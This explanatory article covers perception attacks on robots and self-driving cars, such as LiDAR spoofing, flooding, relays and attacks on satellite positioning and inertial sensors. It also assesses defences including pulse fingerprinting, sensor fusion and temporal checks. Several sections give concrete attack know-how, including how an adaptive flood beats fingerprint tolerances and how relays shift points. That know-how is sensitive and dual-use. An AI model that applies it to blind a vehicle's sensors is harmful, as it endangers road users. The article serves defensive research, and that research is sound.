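# Sensor fusion, coded illumination and temporal consistency checks as defences against perception attacks on robots

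## How robots sense the world and how their sensors are deceived

A perception attack makes a robot act on false information about its surroundings or its own position. The attacker uses a laser, radio transmitter, projector, loudspeaker or printed sign to manipulate what the sensors pick up, without breaking into the robot's software. The robot then treats the misleading data as ordinary measurements. The problem affects self-driving cars, drones, delivery robots and robot arms because they all use sensor data to choose their movements.

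Engineers defend against such attacks in three main ways. They can vary the signal a sensor emits so that a forged reply lacks the right pattern, a technique called coded illumination when the signal is light. They can combine readings from several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion) and raise an alarm when two sensors disagree. They can also compare each reading with what the robot sensed shortly before, which is called a temporal consistency check. How well each defence works depends on how the sensors measure and what an attacker can do to them.

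### What each sensor measures

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensors in two ways. Proprioceptive sensors measure the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, while exteroceptive sensors measure the environment. Passive sensors take in whatever energy reaches them, while active sensors emit energy and measure what comes back. The distinction between passive and active sensors matters for defence because a robot can only put a code into a signal that it emits.

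An ordinary camera is passive. Light passes through a lens onto a grid of pixels, which collect it during an exposure of, for example, 1/30 or 1/125 of a second. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z lands on the image at x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Software must infer both how far away the object is and what it is. Some cameras, common on robots that handle objects indoors, also measure depth by emitting infrared light. They calculate distance from either the distortion of a known pattern or the phase shift of a modulated beam.

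LiDAR is an active sensor that sends out infrared laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. One full scan produces a point cloud from thousands of these measurements. An object 30 metres away returns the pulse after about 200 nanoseconds. If the receiver instead accepts a false pulse that arrives 20 nanoseconds earlier, it places the object 3 metres too close. LiDAR spoofing is possible because a pulse's arrival time does not identify the source of the light.

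Radar does something similar with radio waves. *SoK*, a survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes the type fitted to cars, which transmits a signal of changing frequency, mixes the echo with the outgoing signal, and derives distance and speed from the result. Radar keeps working in fog and rain but is worse than a camera or a LiDAR at telling neighbouring objects apart.

A satellite positioning receiver emits no signals and relies entirely on radio signals from outside the robot. It compares synchronised signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and its clock error.

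Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration and gyroscopes measure rotation, and software adds up these measurements over time to estimate speed, orientation and position. Errors add up too, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 18 metres after one minute. Engineers call this drift and correct it with satellite positions, cameras or other sensors.

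Joint and wheel sensors, known as encoders, usually shine light through slits in a rotating disc and count the pulses. The light stays inside the sensor's housing. According to Gammelli and colleagues, engineers often treat encoders as perfectly accurate because other parts of the robot contribute much larger errors. An encoder is also harder to reach from outside than a lens, which makes it a good standard for checking a camera.

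Vehicles carry several of these sensors because each covers a gap left by the others. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), cameras capture the detail needed to recognise objects, LiDAR measures the three-dimensional layout, and radar provides coverage in bad weather; satellite positioning, inertial sensors and wheel rotation measurements track the vehicle's own motion.

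### From a reading to a movement

When a self-driving car's LiDAR receives an echo from the back of a van stopped 40 metres ahead, the echo becomes one point in the point cloud. A detection model groups that point with its neighbours, draws a box around them and assigns the box a confidence score. A tracker matches the box to one from the previous scan and adds it to the van's track, the sequence of positions that the car assigns to the van. The software uses the track to predict where the van will be next. The planner then selects a lower speed, and a controller converts this into braking force. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can affect the braking.

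The stages run at different rates. In an example drone described by Gammelli and colleagues, object detection runs about 30 times a second, trajectory planning 10 times and flight control 200 times, while the inertial sensors may deliver 1,000 readings a second. To keep up, a check on camera detections has about 33 milliseconds per frame, and a check on flight control has about 5 milliseconds per cycle.

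Errors can also shrink or grow as they pass through a robot's software, so an attack that fools a sensor or a detection model does not necessarily succeed against the robot. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes cases of both. A tracker tolerates an occasional missed detection, so hiding an object for a single frame achieves little. Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, smooths trajectories and may not predict the motion of slow objects, which blocks some attacks that worked on simpler research software. But prediction can also make an error worse. If a false vehicle at medium range seems to be approaching, the system can predict a collision and brake hard.

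Some newer robots do not have these separate stages. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and it does not have to produce a list of tracked objects that a defence could inspect. Zhang and colleagues exclude such end-to-end systems from their analysis, so their findings apply only to the staged design.

### False signals and misleading objects

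Perception attacks come in two kinds. In spoofing, the attacker sends a false physical signal that the sensor records as a real measurement. A laser pulse timed to look like an echo, for example, puts false points in a lidar's point cloud. With an adversarial object or patch, the sensor measures correctly, but the model misinterprets the data. For instance, a camera may record the true colours of a sticker on a sign, or a lidar the true positions of points on an oddly shaped box, and the model still gets the wrong result.

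The difference between adversarial attacks and spoofing determines which defences can help. An adversarial object reflects the LiDAR's own pulse with its code intact, so checking the code will not detect the attack. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies adversarial attacks as digital and spoofing as physical. That division is too simple for robots, because a printed patch is a physical object designed to fool a model.

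Projected light falls somewhere between the two. When an attacker projects the image of a sign onto a wall, the camera correctly records real light, but the attacker produces that light and can switch it off at any time. Zhang and colleagues mention one attack that projects the image only in short bursts to escape anomaly detectors.

Attackers can spoof a sensor with a type of signal it is not meant to measure. The tiny mechanical parts in many gyroscopes and accelerometers vibrate when sound hits them at their resonant frequency, and the sensor reports the vibration as motion. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace a class of weaknesses to unintended responses like this one, which ordinary accuracy tests largely overlook and datasheets do not list.

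Attacks can make a robot detect an object that isn't there, miss one that is, or misjudge an object's position. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe the best-documented road test of the first kind in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. From the roadside, they added more than 1,000 false points to the LiDAR scan of a car driving at 60 km/h. This form of attack depends on a predictable scan pattern, which many recent LiDARs lack.

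The same team also used a removal attack to hide objects. It succeeded at least 96% of the time against the car at 60 km/h, down to 20 metres, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed. In a separate test, a car controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system, failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it. Earlier experiments had reached at most 5 km/h, so critics could reasonably doubt that they mattered on a road, but the new results make that doubt much harder to sustain for LiDAR.

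An attacker can make an object appear to move by shifting its measured position or by shifting the robot's estimate of its own position, which displaces everything on the robot's map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shifted the robot's position estimate with false LiDAR points that disrupt the matching of one scan to the next. They detected the attack by comparing the resulting estimate with the motion measured by the inertial sensors. The number of points an attacker can forge has grown quickly. The first such attacks injected a few hundred, whereas *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites one that controls 99% of the points across an 83-degree angle, about 7,000 in all.

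Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception. A defence that detects the failure is useful in both cases, but its alarm does not prove that an attack took place.

### What the three defences have in common

Each defence compares a reading with something else that the attacker would also have to forge. A LiDAR with a coded signal varies its pulses in a secret pattern that the attacker cannot predict, and accepts only returns that match. A cross-sensor check compares one sensor with another, so an attacker who puts a false car in the point cloud must also put a matching one in the camera image. A temporal consistency check compares the reading with recent ones, and flags a van that suddenly appears 10 metres ahead or one that vanishes from an open road after the robot has tracked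 it for three seconds.

Each of these defences compares a sensor's reading with a reference, so it is only as reliable as that reference. Coded illumination fails if the attacker can guess the code or flood the receiver with pulses until one happens to match. Xiao and colleagues stress that cross-checking assumes some sensors remain uncompromised, which attacks on several sensors at once are designed to violate. A temporal check is also unreliable if the attack began before the robot first sensed the object, because the history is then false too.

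Zhang and colleagues also list other defences: more robust AI models, monitors that check the planner and controller for unsafe behaviour, and schemes in which several vehicles compare their data. A designer can add these to sensor fusion, coded illumination or temporal consistency checks.

### Writing down a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can do. Without one, a claim that a defence "stops LiDAR spoofing" has no definite meaning. The model should include which sensors the attacker can reach, from where and for how long, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

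The roadside experiment of Sato and colleagues provides a usable threat model. The attacker can reach only the LiDAR and knows its height in advance. The equipment stands beside a straight, flat road and starts working when the car is about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the car covers the 90 metres between that point and its braking distance in about 5.4 seconds. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes about 54 scans in that time, and a defence must raise its alarm within those scans, preferably early.

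The range of attacks varies greatly between sensors. Xiao and colleagues graded published attacks by range, price and size of equipment. Researchers have blinded optical sensors with cheap lasers from more than 10 metres away. The longest range they found for disturbing motion sensors with sound was 7.7 metres, and most attacks by radiated electromagnetic interference needed bulky, expensive equipment and worked only at very short range. A loudspeaker therefore threatens a robot in a warehouse aisle more than a drone at altitude.

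The attacker's knowledge needs the most careful definition, because researchers use the same terms for different things. In general, a white-box attacker knows the system fully, a grey-box attacker knows part of it and a black-box attacker knows nothing of its inner workings. Xing and colleagues apply these terms to knowledge of the robot's software and models, whereas Sato and colleagues apply them to knowledge of the LiDAR, so their white-box attacker knows its scan pattern and where it is scanning at a given instant. A good threat model therefore covers the attacker's knowledge of the sensor, the perception model and the defence separately. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are harder to stop, so a defence that nobody has tested against one has been only partly evaluated.

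Threat models can also overstate an attacker's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues question one attack that computes false satellite signals from the victim's LiDAR data, which a distant attacker is unlikely to have.

### Precision and continuity

Zhang and colleagues rate attacks on several properties, and two of them, precision and continuity, explain much of what defences might be able to exploit. Precision is how exactly the attacker can control the error. It is low if the error is uncontrolled, medium if the attacker aims at a particular error but with considerable uncertainty, and high if control is exact and reliable. Continuity is how long the attacker can sustain the error. It is low if the error lasts a single frame, medium if it appears in several frames with gaps, and high if it appears in every frame.

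Precision and continuity are both hard to achieve outside a laboratory. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and objects in the way all reduce precision, and the attacker rarely knows the victim's exact state. Satellite spoofing is often precise only to within metres. A LiDAR object is harder to forge at close range, because a near object should return a dense and detailed set of points. Zhang and colleagues rate any attack that succeeds in under 90% of frames as medium at best for continuity. If frames were independent, an attack with a 90% success rate per frame would have only a 35% chance of succeeding in ten frames in a row. This figure is a rough guide, because real frames are not independent and a tracker may fill in frames where the attack fails.

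The defences raise these requirements. A cross-sensor check requires more precision, because the forgery must agree with a second sensor to within the normal error of both. A temporal consistency check requires more continuity and precision, because each false position must follow plausibly from the last. The noisier the genuine readings are, the further a forged one can deviate without failing the check. If two working sensors often differ by a metre, a forged reading can be off by about a metre without being detected.

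The ratings are judgements that two experts made by hand from published papers, settling their differences by discussion. Fifteen researchers in the field reviewed samples of the work and approved of most of it, but gave its treatment of uncertainty the lowest marks. Precision and continuity are useful criteria for assessing an attack paper, but there are not yet established measurements of them to look up.

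### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe a detector at a given setting. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that it wrongly flags. If a test contains 100 attacked readings and 1,000 normal ones, and the detector flags 90 of the attacked readings and 20 of the normal ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Both rates depend on the unit being counted. A detector that flags only one attacked scan in ten has a low detection rate per scan, but may still catch nearly every attack that lasts for 50 scans.

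Most detectors give each reading a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If two attacked readings score 0.9 and 0.6, and three normal ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked reading scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

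AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it counts performance at thresholds that no robot could use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may still miss most attacks at the very low false alarm rate that a moving vehicle needs. These figures also differ from the success rate in an attack paper, which usually measures the effect on an undefended system.

The table below shows which of the three defences could detect each main type of attack. "Yes" means that the attack would leave a mismatch that the check could detect in principle, though existing detectors may not do so reliably.

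| Attack | Coded signal | Cross-sensor check | Temporal consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses invent an object in a LiDAR scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it appears or moves implausibly |
| Laser pulses hide an object from a LiDAR | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the robot had already tracked it |
| Radio signals invent an object for a radar | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it appears or moves implausibly |
| False satellite signals shift the robot's position | No, the robot emits nothing | Yes, against inertial or wheel sensors | Yes for a jump, hardly for a slow drift |
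| Sound disturbs an inertial sensor | No | Yes | Yes, if the reported motion is implausible |
| A projector casts a false image before a camera | Yes, if the robot lights the scene itself | Yes, if the image imitates a solid object | Yes, if it appears suddenly |
| A printed patch misleads a camera model | No, it reflects coded light normally | Yes, if another sensor detects the object | Yes, if the error comes and goes |
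| A shaped object misleads a LiDAR model | No, it returns the genuine pulse | Yes, if the camera model is not misled too | Yes, if the error comes and goes |
| A coordinated attack gives several sensors matching false readings | Only on sensors that use a code | No, if the readings agree closely enough | Yes, if the shared story breaks with the past |

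## Making a LiDAR or radar recognise its own signal

A LiDAR or radar can put a secret pattern into the signal it emits and reject any reply that lacks it. The pattern works like a password, except that the sensor has to broadcast it to everything in front of it, including the attacker. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sampling Race* that the sensor also has no stored answer to check a reply against, because the right answer depends on the surroundings it is trying to measure.

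The pattern therefore has to stay secret only until the genuine echo returns, which for a LiDAR usually takes less than a microsecond.

### Random silences

PyCRA (2015), short for physical challenge-response authentication, uses the simplest pattern, on and off. At random moments the sensor briefly stops emitting but keeps receiving. Once the genuine echoes die away, the receiver should measure only noise. If the energy stays above the normal noise level, something else is transmitting, and the system raises an alarm. A LiDAR would have to wait for the last echoes before running the test, because light takes a microsecond to return from 150 metres.

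The PyCRA paper demonstrates the method on magnetic wheel-speed sensors and RFID tags and presents it as a general defence for active sensors. PyCRA catches an attacker who transmits without tracking the sensor's signal, because the attacker's signal continues when the sensor goes silent. The sensor measures nothing during these silences, so long or frequent ones can leave a robot's controller without the data it needs. An alarm also does not restore the reading that the attacker corrupted.

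A year later, Shin and colleagues showed how to bypass the scheme, first in theory and then in hardware. They built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter, which counts the drops in an infusion line, and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. *Sampling Race* traces the weakness to PyCRA's only secret, which is when the emitter switches. An attacker who watches the emitter can see each switch as soon as it happens.

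Suppose a receiver takes a sample every 5 microseconds and the emitter switches off just after one of them. If the attacker's circuit detects the change and stops transmitting within 3 microseconds, the next sample contains only noise and the check does not detect the attack.

The receiver must check for foreign signals before the fastest plausible attacker can react. Faster sampling helps, but attackers can buy faster electronics too. Anyone who calls a silence test secure should be able to state the longest time before the receiver checks and the shortest attacker reaction time that the test can withstand.

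Distance measurement offers a better way to satisfy the rule. An attacker 30 metres away cannot detect a pulse until 100 nanoseconds after it leaves the LiDAR, and a reply takes another 100 nanoseconds to return. Echoes from anything nearer arrive before that. If every pulse carries a fresh code, an attacker who waits to read the code will reply too late to forge an object closer than 30 metres.

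### Random firing times

An attacker has to predict when a LiDAR will fire its pulses to place a false object close to a car. This is easy with older models because they fire on a fixed schedule. The attacker detects the beam as it sweeps past, uses the known scan pattern to work out when the next pulses will leave, and times a false echo to match the desired distance.

Timing randomisation varies the gap between firings so that an attacker cannot predict the next one. The LiDAR measures from the actual firing time, so genuine distances remain correct. A forged pulse arrives early or late by Δt, which places its point cΔt/2 away from where the attacker wanted it.

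*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps in a study of nine LiDARs. Three were older Velodyne models (the VLP-16, VLP-32c and VLS-128). Five newer ones randomise their timing (the Ouster OS1-32, Robosense Helios 5515, Livox Horizon, Intel RealSense L515 and Leddar Pixell), and the Hesai XT32 uses pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and security was a side effect.

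Earlier spoofing experiments had relied almost entirely on the VLP-16. Of the seven LiDARs on which the team measured the injection of false points, the VLP-16 was the only one on which it could draw a chosen shape, such as a car or a person. The false points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. The VLP-32c happens to resist this attack because it fires two lasers at once. The attacker's broad beam hits both receivers, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance.

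Random timing also made detection models less likely to detect a false car. The team simulated this with five detector designs trained on KITTI, a standard set of driving scans. The false car was detected in 80 to 100% of cases without randomisation, depending on the design, and in 16 to 34% on average with randomisation. The training data had an even larger effect. One design detected the false car in 10% of cases on average when trained on data from Baidu's Apollo, and in every case when trained on the nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect half-hidden cars but also makes it easy to fool.

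The simulated figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the simulations assumed stronger randomisation than Sato and colleagues had measured. The gaps between the Helios's firings had a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which by the formula above moves a point by 0.75 metres. The team lists 1.5 metres, and its distances for the other four randomised LiDARs also appear to be double what they should be.

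### Why flooding still hides objects

Random pulse timing makes it harder for an attacker to control the distance at which false returns appear, but it doesn't enable the receiver to identify and reject the attacker's pulses. An attacker who only wants to hide an object doesn't need to control that distance.

In a flooding attack, the attacker sends pulses faster than the LiDAR fires, so at least one arrives during each measurement. The LiDAR normally keeps the strongest return, and a laser shining straight into the receiver is stronger than light scattered back by a car. The LiDAR then places the point at a random distance along the same line of sight instead of on the car. At a million pulses per second, that distance can be anything from 0 to 150 metres. Some points fall outside the LiDAR's range and disappear, and the rest scatter like noise.

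The table shows Sato and colleagues' indoor measurements. The percentages refer to the points within the angle that the attack reached. A synchronised attack produced the false points on the two Velodyne models, and random pulses produced them on the others.

| LiDAR | Protection | False points added | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
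| Helios 5515 | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 (80%) |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 (91%) |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 (2%) |

Two of the low results are weak evidence about random timing. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, and the attack beam covered only the middle of it, where other vehicles appear. The OS1-32 uses 865-nanometre light, but the team's lasers emitted at 905 nanometres, and the team could not buy a strong enough laser at the rarer wavelength. An uncommon wavelength makes an attack harder, but only if the LiDAR filters out other light. The L515 also uses a rare wavelength, 860 nanometres, but it was open to attack because it has no such filter. The advantage would also shrink if more manufacturers adopted the same wavelength and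 suitable lasers became easier to buy.

In an outdoor test, flooding hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 frames of a ten-second recording. The team then simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the sedan, the car hit the sedan in every run with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c or the Helios. With the XT32, there were no collisions in 70 runs over seven starting distances.

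### Pulse fingerprinting

The XT32 did better because it checks each return before using it. Hesai does not publish the method, but measurements of the emitted light suggest how it works. For each distance measurement, the LiDAR sends two pulses separated by a randomly chosen time interval. The receiver then searches the incoming light for two pulses with the same spacing, within some tolerance. It calculates the distance from the matching pair's arrival time and ignores pulses without a match.

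A genuine echo preserves the spacing between pulses almost exactly. A car approaching at 60 km/h moves less than a hundredth of a millimetre between two pulses 450 nanoseconds apart. The tolerance on the spacing has to allow only for errors in the electronics and noise in weak echoes, so a designer can make it narrow.

Fingerprinting protected the XT32 much better against attacks that hide objects than against attacks that add false ones. Random pulses sometimes matched the interval by chance and produced 113 false points. That is too few to hide a car, because detectors can still use the car's remaining points. But many detectors will report a car if an attacker can get even 100 random points from a car's shape accepted. Sato and colleagues found in simulation that thinning a false car to 100 points reduced the attack's success by only 3% on average.

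A longer code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total light that a LiDAR may emit. Dividing the same energy among N pulses gives each pulse 1/N of the power and reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value. Two pulses reduce the range by about 29%, and four halve it. Sato and colleagues suggest using light at 1,550 nanometres, which is less dangerous to the eye and would allow more power, and codes that get more variety from fewer pulses.

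### An attack designed for the fingerprint

The XT32's defence worked until the same group designed an attack to defeat fingerprinting. Flooding produces evenly spaced pulses, and any two with the right spacing can pass as a genuine pair. Placing the pulses closer together makes such a match more likely.

Suppose a LiDAR picks a random spacing between 250 and 450 nanoseconds for its pulse pair, and accepts any returning pair whose spacing is within 10 nanoseconds of that. An attacker floods it with a pulse every 100 nanoseconds, which creates pairs spaced at every multiple of 100 nanoseconds. If the LiDAR picked 306 nanoseconds, the pairs spaced at 300 pass, but if it picked 337, the closest pairs are 37 nanoseconds off and fail. The acceptance window covers 20 of every 100 nanoseconds, so the flood matches 20% of the time. With a pulse every 20 nanoseconds, every spacing the LiDAR could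 pick is within 10 nanoseconds of a match, so the flood always passes.

For a tolerance of ±τ and a spacing T between attack pulses, the chance of a match is 2τ/T, up to a maximum of 1. A defender who halves τ therefore forces the attacker to send twice as many pulses for the same chance of a match.

Sending more pulses is hard because a laser that fires too often overheats and loses power, and the false pulses must be stronger than the real echo. In the 2025 study that included the road tests, Sato and colleagues found that plain flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted LiDARs, the XT32 and the Hesai AT128. Their adaptive version fires mainly while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool down in between. It removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of the AT128's within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

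From the pulse rates this took, the team inferred acceptance windows of about 42 nanoseconds (±21) for the XT32 and 67 nanoseconds (±33) for the AT128. The check on a third LiDAR, the Livox Mid-360, was so loose that plain flooding got past it. A datasheet that lists pulse fingerprinting is therefore of little use unless the manufacturer also gives the tolerance, and buyers who cannot get that figure would have to measure it.

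The attack becomes less effective over a wider area because the laser has less time to cool. Against the XT32, the share of points removed fell from 96% at 20 degrees to 38% at 60 degrees. The attacker also needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing, which is simple when it rotates at a steady speed. Scanning in an unpredictable order would prevent this, but a LiDAR with a spinning head could hardly do so.

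Outdoors, the adaptive attack hid a car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of cases over 15 seconds. The road tests used the AT128, which has fingerprinting, on a vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The results varied with distance and are meaningful only when compared with the detector's normal performance, because it often missed the pedestrian without any attack. The figure of at least 96% from the road tests described earlier is for plain flooding of a Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting.

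| Distance from pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% |

Beyond 40 metres the attack clearly defeated the fingerprint. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, and in the last 10 metres the detector missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it, which suggests that the close-range figures are unreliable. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker results at short range mainly to their own equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's beam and so did not fire. They describe ways to fix this, so designers should not rely on the attack being weaker at short range. For a car that brakes in 20 metres at this speed, failing to detect a pedestrian until 40 metres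 away is dangerous but need not cause a collision if the detector works from then on. The detector used here did not work well enough to show whether the car would have avoided one.

### Adding a code in pulse strength

If an attacker can match the interval between a LiDAR's two pulses by sending enough pulses, a designer can add a second property that more pulses do not automatically match. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that randomises the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the time between them.

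For each shot k, the LiDAR picks an interval Δt_k and a ratio r_k between the strengths of the first and second pulses. The receiver measures the same two quantities, Δt and r, in every incoming pair, and accepts the pair only if

|Δt − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r − r_k| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances. The ratio is a better code than the strength itself, because nobody knows in advance how much light a surface will return. Suppose that the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3. A dark coat may return only a tenth of the light that a white wall does, but it weakens both pulses equally, so the ratio is still 5:3. A flood of equally strong pulses has a ratio of 1:1 and fails, even where the interval matches.

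The receiver must now measure strength accurately, which usually takes a fast converter that runs all the time and uses a lot of power. Nonaka and colleagues built a chip that converts only three samples around each pulse peak. Its receiving circuit uses 3.1 milliwatts per channel, 60% less than the 2024 LiDAR chip they compare it with. The prototype measured distances up to 120 metres on bright targets and 50 metres on dark ones. The power figure is encouraging for cars because it suggests that this kind of check need not increase the receiver's power use.

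In a much more limited security test, the team flooded the prototype while it measured a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the new check, but 73% succeeded with it, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. Both versions succeeded every time when there was no attack.

But the researchers applied the strength check to recordings, after scanning the scene twice under attack with the laser at a different strength each time. The prototype did not send coded pairs and check them as they returned. The tests were indoors and covered only the original flooding attack. The 73% is evidence that pulse strength can separate real echoes from an ordinary flood, but how a complete sensor would perform on a road is still unknown.

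An adaptive attacker could also vary the strength of the pulses. Suppose the flood against the invented LiDAR has a pulse every 20 nanoseconds, and a pair of random strengths has a 10% chance of matching the ratio. An echo from 120 metres takes 800 nanoseconds to return, and in that time the flood contains about 25 pairs spaced 300 nanoseconds apart. If those pairs were independent, the chance that at least one had the right ratio would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Real attackers would find it hard to control a laser that quickly, and Nonaka and colleagues expect matching both properties to be very difficult in practice. But nobody has tried this attack against their design, and the history of the XT32 is a reason to try it before relying on the design.

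No code can stop strong false light from saturating the receiver or covering the real echo. The receiver preserves the ratio only while it responds in proportion to the light. If attack pulses cover the real echo, the check may reject every forgery and still leave the LiDAR with no distance to report. The car's software should treat that direction as unknown, because treating a rejected measurement as empty road would give the attacker the same result as successfully removing the object.

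### What a relay can still falsify

A relay receives the LiDAR's own pulses and sends them back after a delay. If it copies them faithfully, the interval and strength ratio are correct, so fingerprinting accepts the copy. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their design needs other defences against relays.

A relay can still only delay the signal. If it stands D metres away and adds a delay of δ, its false point appears at D + cδ/2. A relay on the back of a van 20 metres ahead that adds 100 nanoseconds would make the van appear 35 metres away, but no added delay could make it appear 10 metres away. This makes relays poor at creating phantom obstacles in front of a car but potentially good at making a real obstacle look farther away.

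Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Illusion and Dazzle*, made false points appear nearer than the device relaying the LiDAR's pulses. A relay can do this if the LiDAR's firing times are predictable, because the attacker can delay a pulse until the LiDAR is detecting echoes from a later one. If the LiDAR uses a new code each time it fires, it will normally reject the delayed copy, which carries an old code.

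The type of LiDAR also affects how many directions a relay can spoof at once. A scanning LiDAR sends a narrow beam, so a relay receives light only when the beam points at it, and the false points it creates lie in that one direction. A flash LiDAR lights a large part of the scene at once, so a relay can create false points in many directions at the same time. When Sato and colleagues relayed pulses to the Leddar Pixell, a flash LiDAR that works row by row, an entire row of points moved far into the distance.

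Because a relayed signal always arrives late, the sensor could keep the earliest return with a valid code instead of the strongest. It would then register the van's true surface rather than the delayed copy. However, rain, dust and spray also produce genuine early returns, so the car might brake for them. The rule also fails if the attacker drowns out the real echo. A radar that measures the van at 20 metres would be a more dependable check, provided the attacker cannot deceive the radar in the same way.

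### Recovering the echo from the raw signal

All of these schemes require a LiDAR that emits coded pulses. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that jamming usually covers the genuine echo without erasing it. For each direction, a LiDAR records a full waveform, which is the strength of the incoming light at each moment. It then picks a peak, usually the strongest, and discards the rest of the waveform, which often still contains the true echo.

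It is difficult to tell which peak in the received signal is the real echo. Many recent LiDARs fire several lasers at once, and their echoes arrive at different times because the lasers hit surfaces at different distances. The attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so each attack pulse reaches all the receivers at the same time. PULSAR-Net, a neural network published in April 2026, compares the receivers' waveforms and labels each moment as background, real echo or attack. The parts labelled as attack are then removed, and the strongest remaining peak is taken as the echo.

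The team trained the network on simulated attacks because recording real ones on many roads would be impractical. When simulated attacks flooded nuScenes scans and five lasers fired together, the network placed 86% of the attacked points within half a metre of their true distance. With a single laser, which gives the network nothing to compare, the figure was 68%. Subtracting the average waveform of the five receivers recovered only 38% of the points, because some attack pulses survived and the subtraction weakened the real echoes.

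For the real-world test, the team worked with a LiDAR manufacturer on a sensor that outputs full waveforms and fires 96 lasers at once. They flooded it and counted how many of the hidden vehicles a detector could find after reconstruction. The detector found 92% when the sensor was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The second figure is harder to interpret because the team had no attack-free recording of the same drives to show how many vehicles the detector would normally have found.

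Dual-domain fingerprinting and PULSAR-Net both have a headline figure of 73%, but the figures are not comparable. The first is for single distance measurements in an indoor scene, and the second is for whole vehicles seen from a moving sensor. A detector can find a vehicle even when many of its points are missing.

PULSAR-Net has been tested under more realistic conditions and does not need new pulses or more laser power. However, it needs a fast processor and waveforms that most LiDARs discard. It ran at 32 scans per second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. It also relies on learned features of a flood instead of a secret code, and its real-world test used only plain flooding. A relay that copied one echo, or an attacker who managed to light the receivers differently, would not produce the repeated pattern that the network learned to remove. A manufacturer could combine the two methods,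 using the code to identify genuine pairs and the waveform to find echoes buried by stronger pulses. To save computing power, the network could run only when a separate detector finds an attack, as Yoshida and colleagues suggest. Such detectors can look for scrambled points or objects that vanish between scans.

### Random radar signals

A car radar can hide its pattern in frequency. It sends a chirp, a signal that rises steadily in frequency, and measures distance from the difference in frequency between the echo and the outgoing signal. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 50 metres lags by a third of a microsecond and produces a difference of 10 megahertz. If the radar picks a new starting frequency for every chirp and the attacker's guess is wrong by 200 megahertz, the forged echo produces a difference of about 200 megahertz, which an ordinary receiver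 filters out. Randomising how steeply the frequency rises also helps, because a forged chirp with the wrong slope spreads into background noise instead of forming a clear object. Some LiDARs use the same principle, and Nonaka and colleagues note that it gives them some natural resistance to false light, at a cost that many carmakers will not accept.

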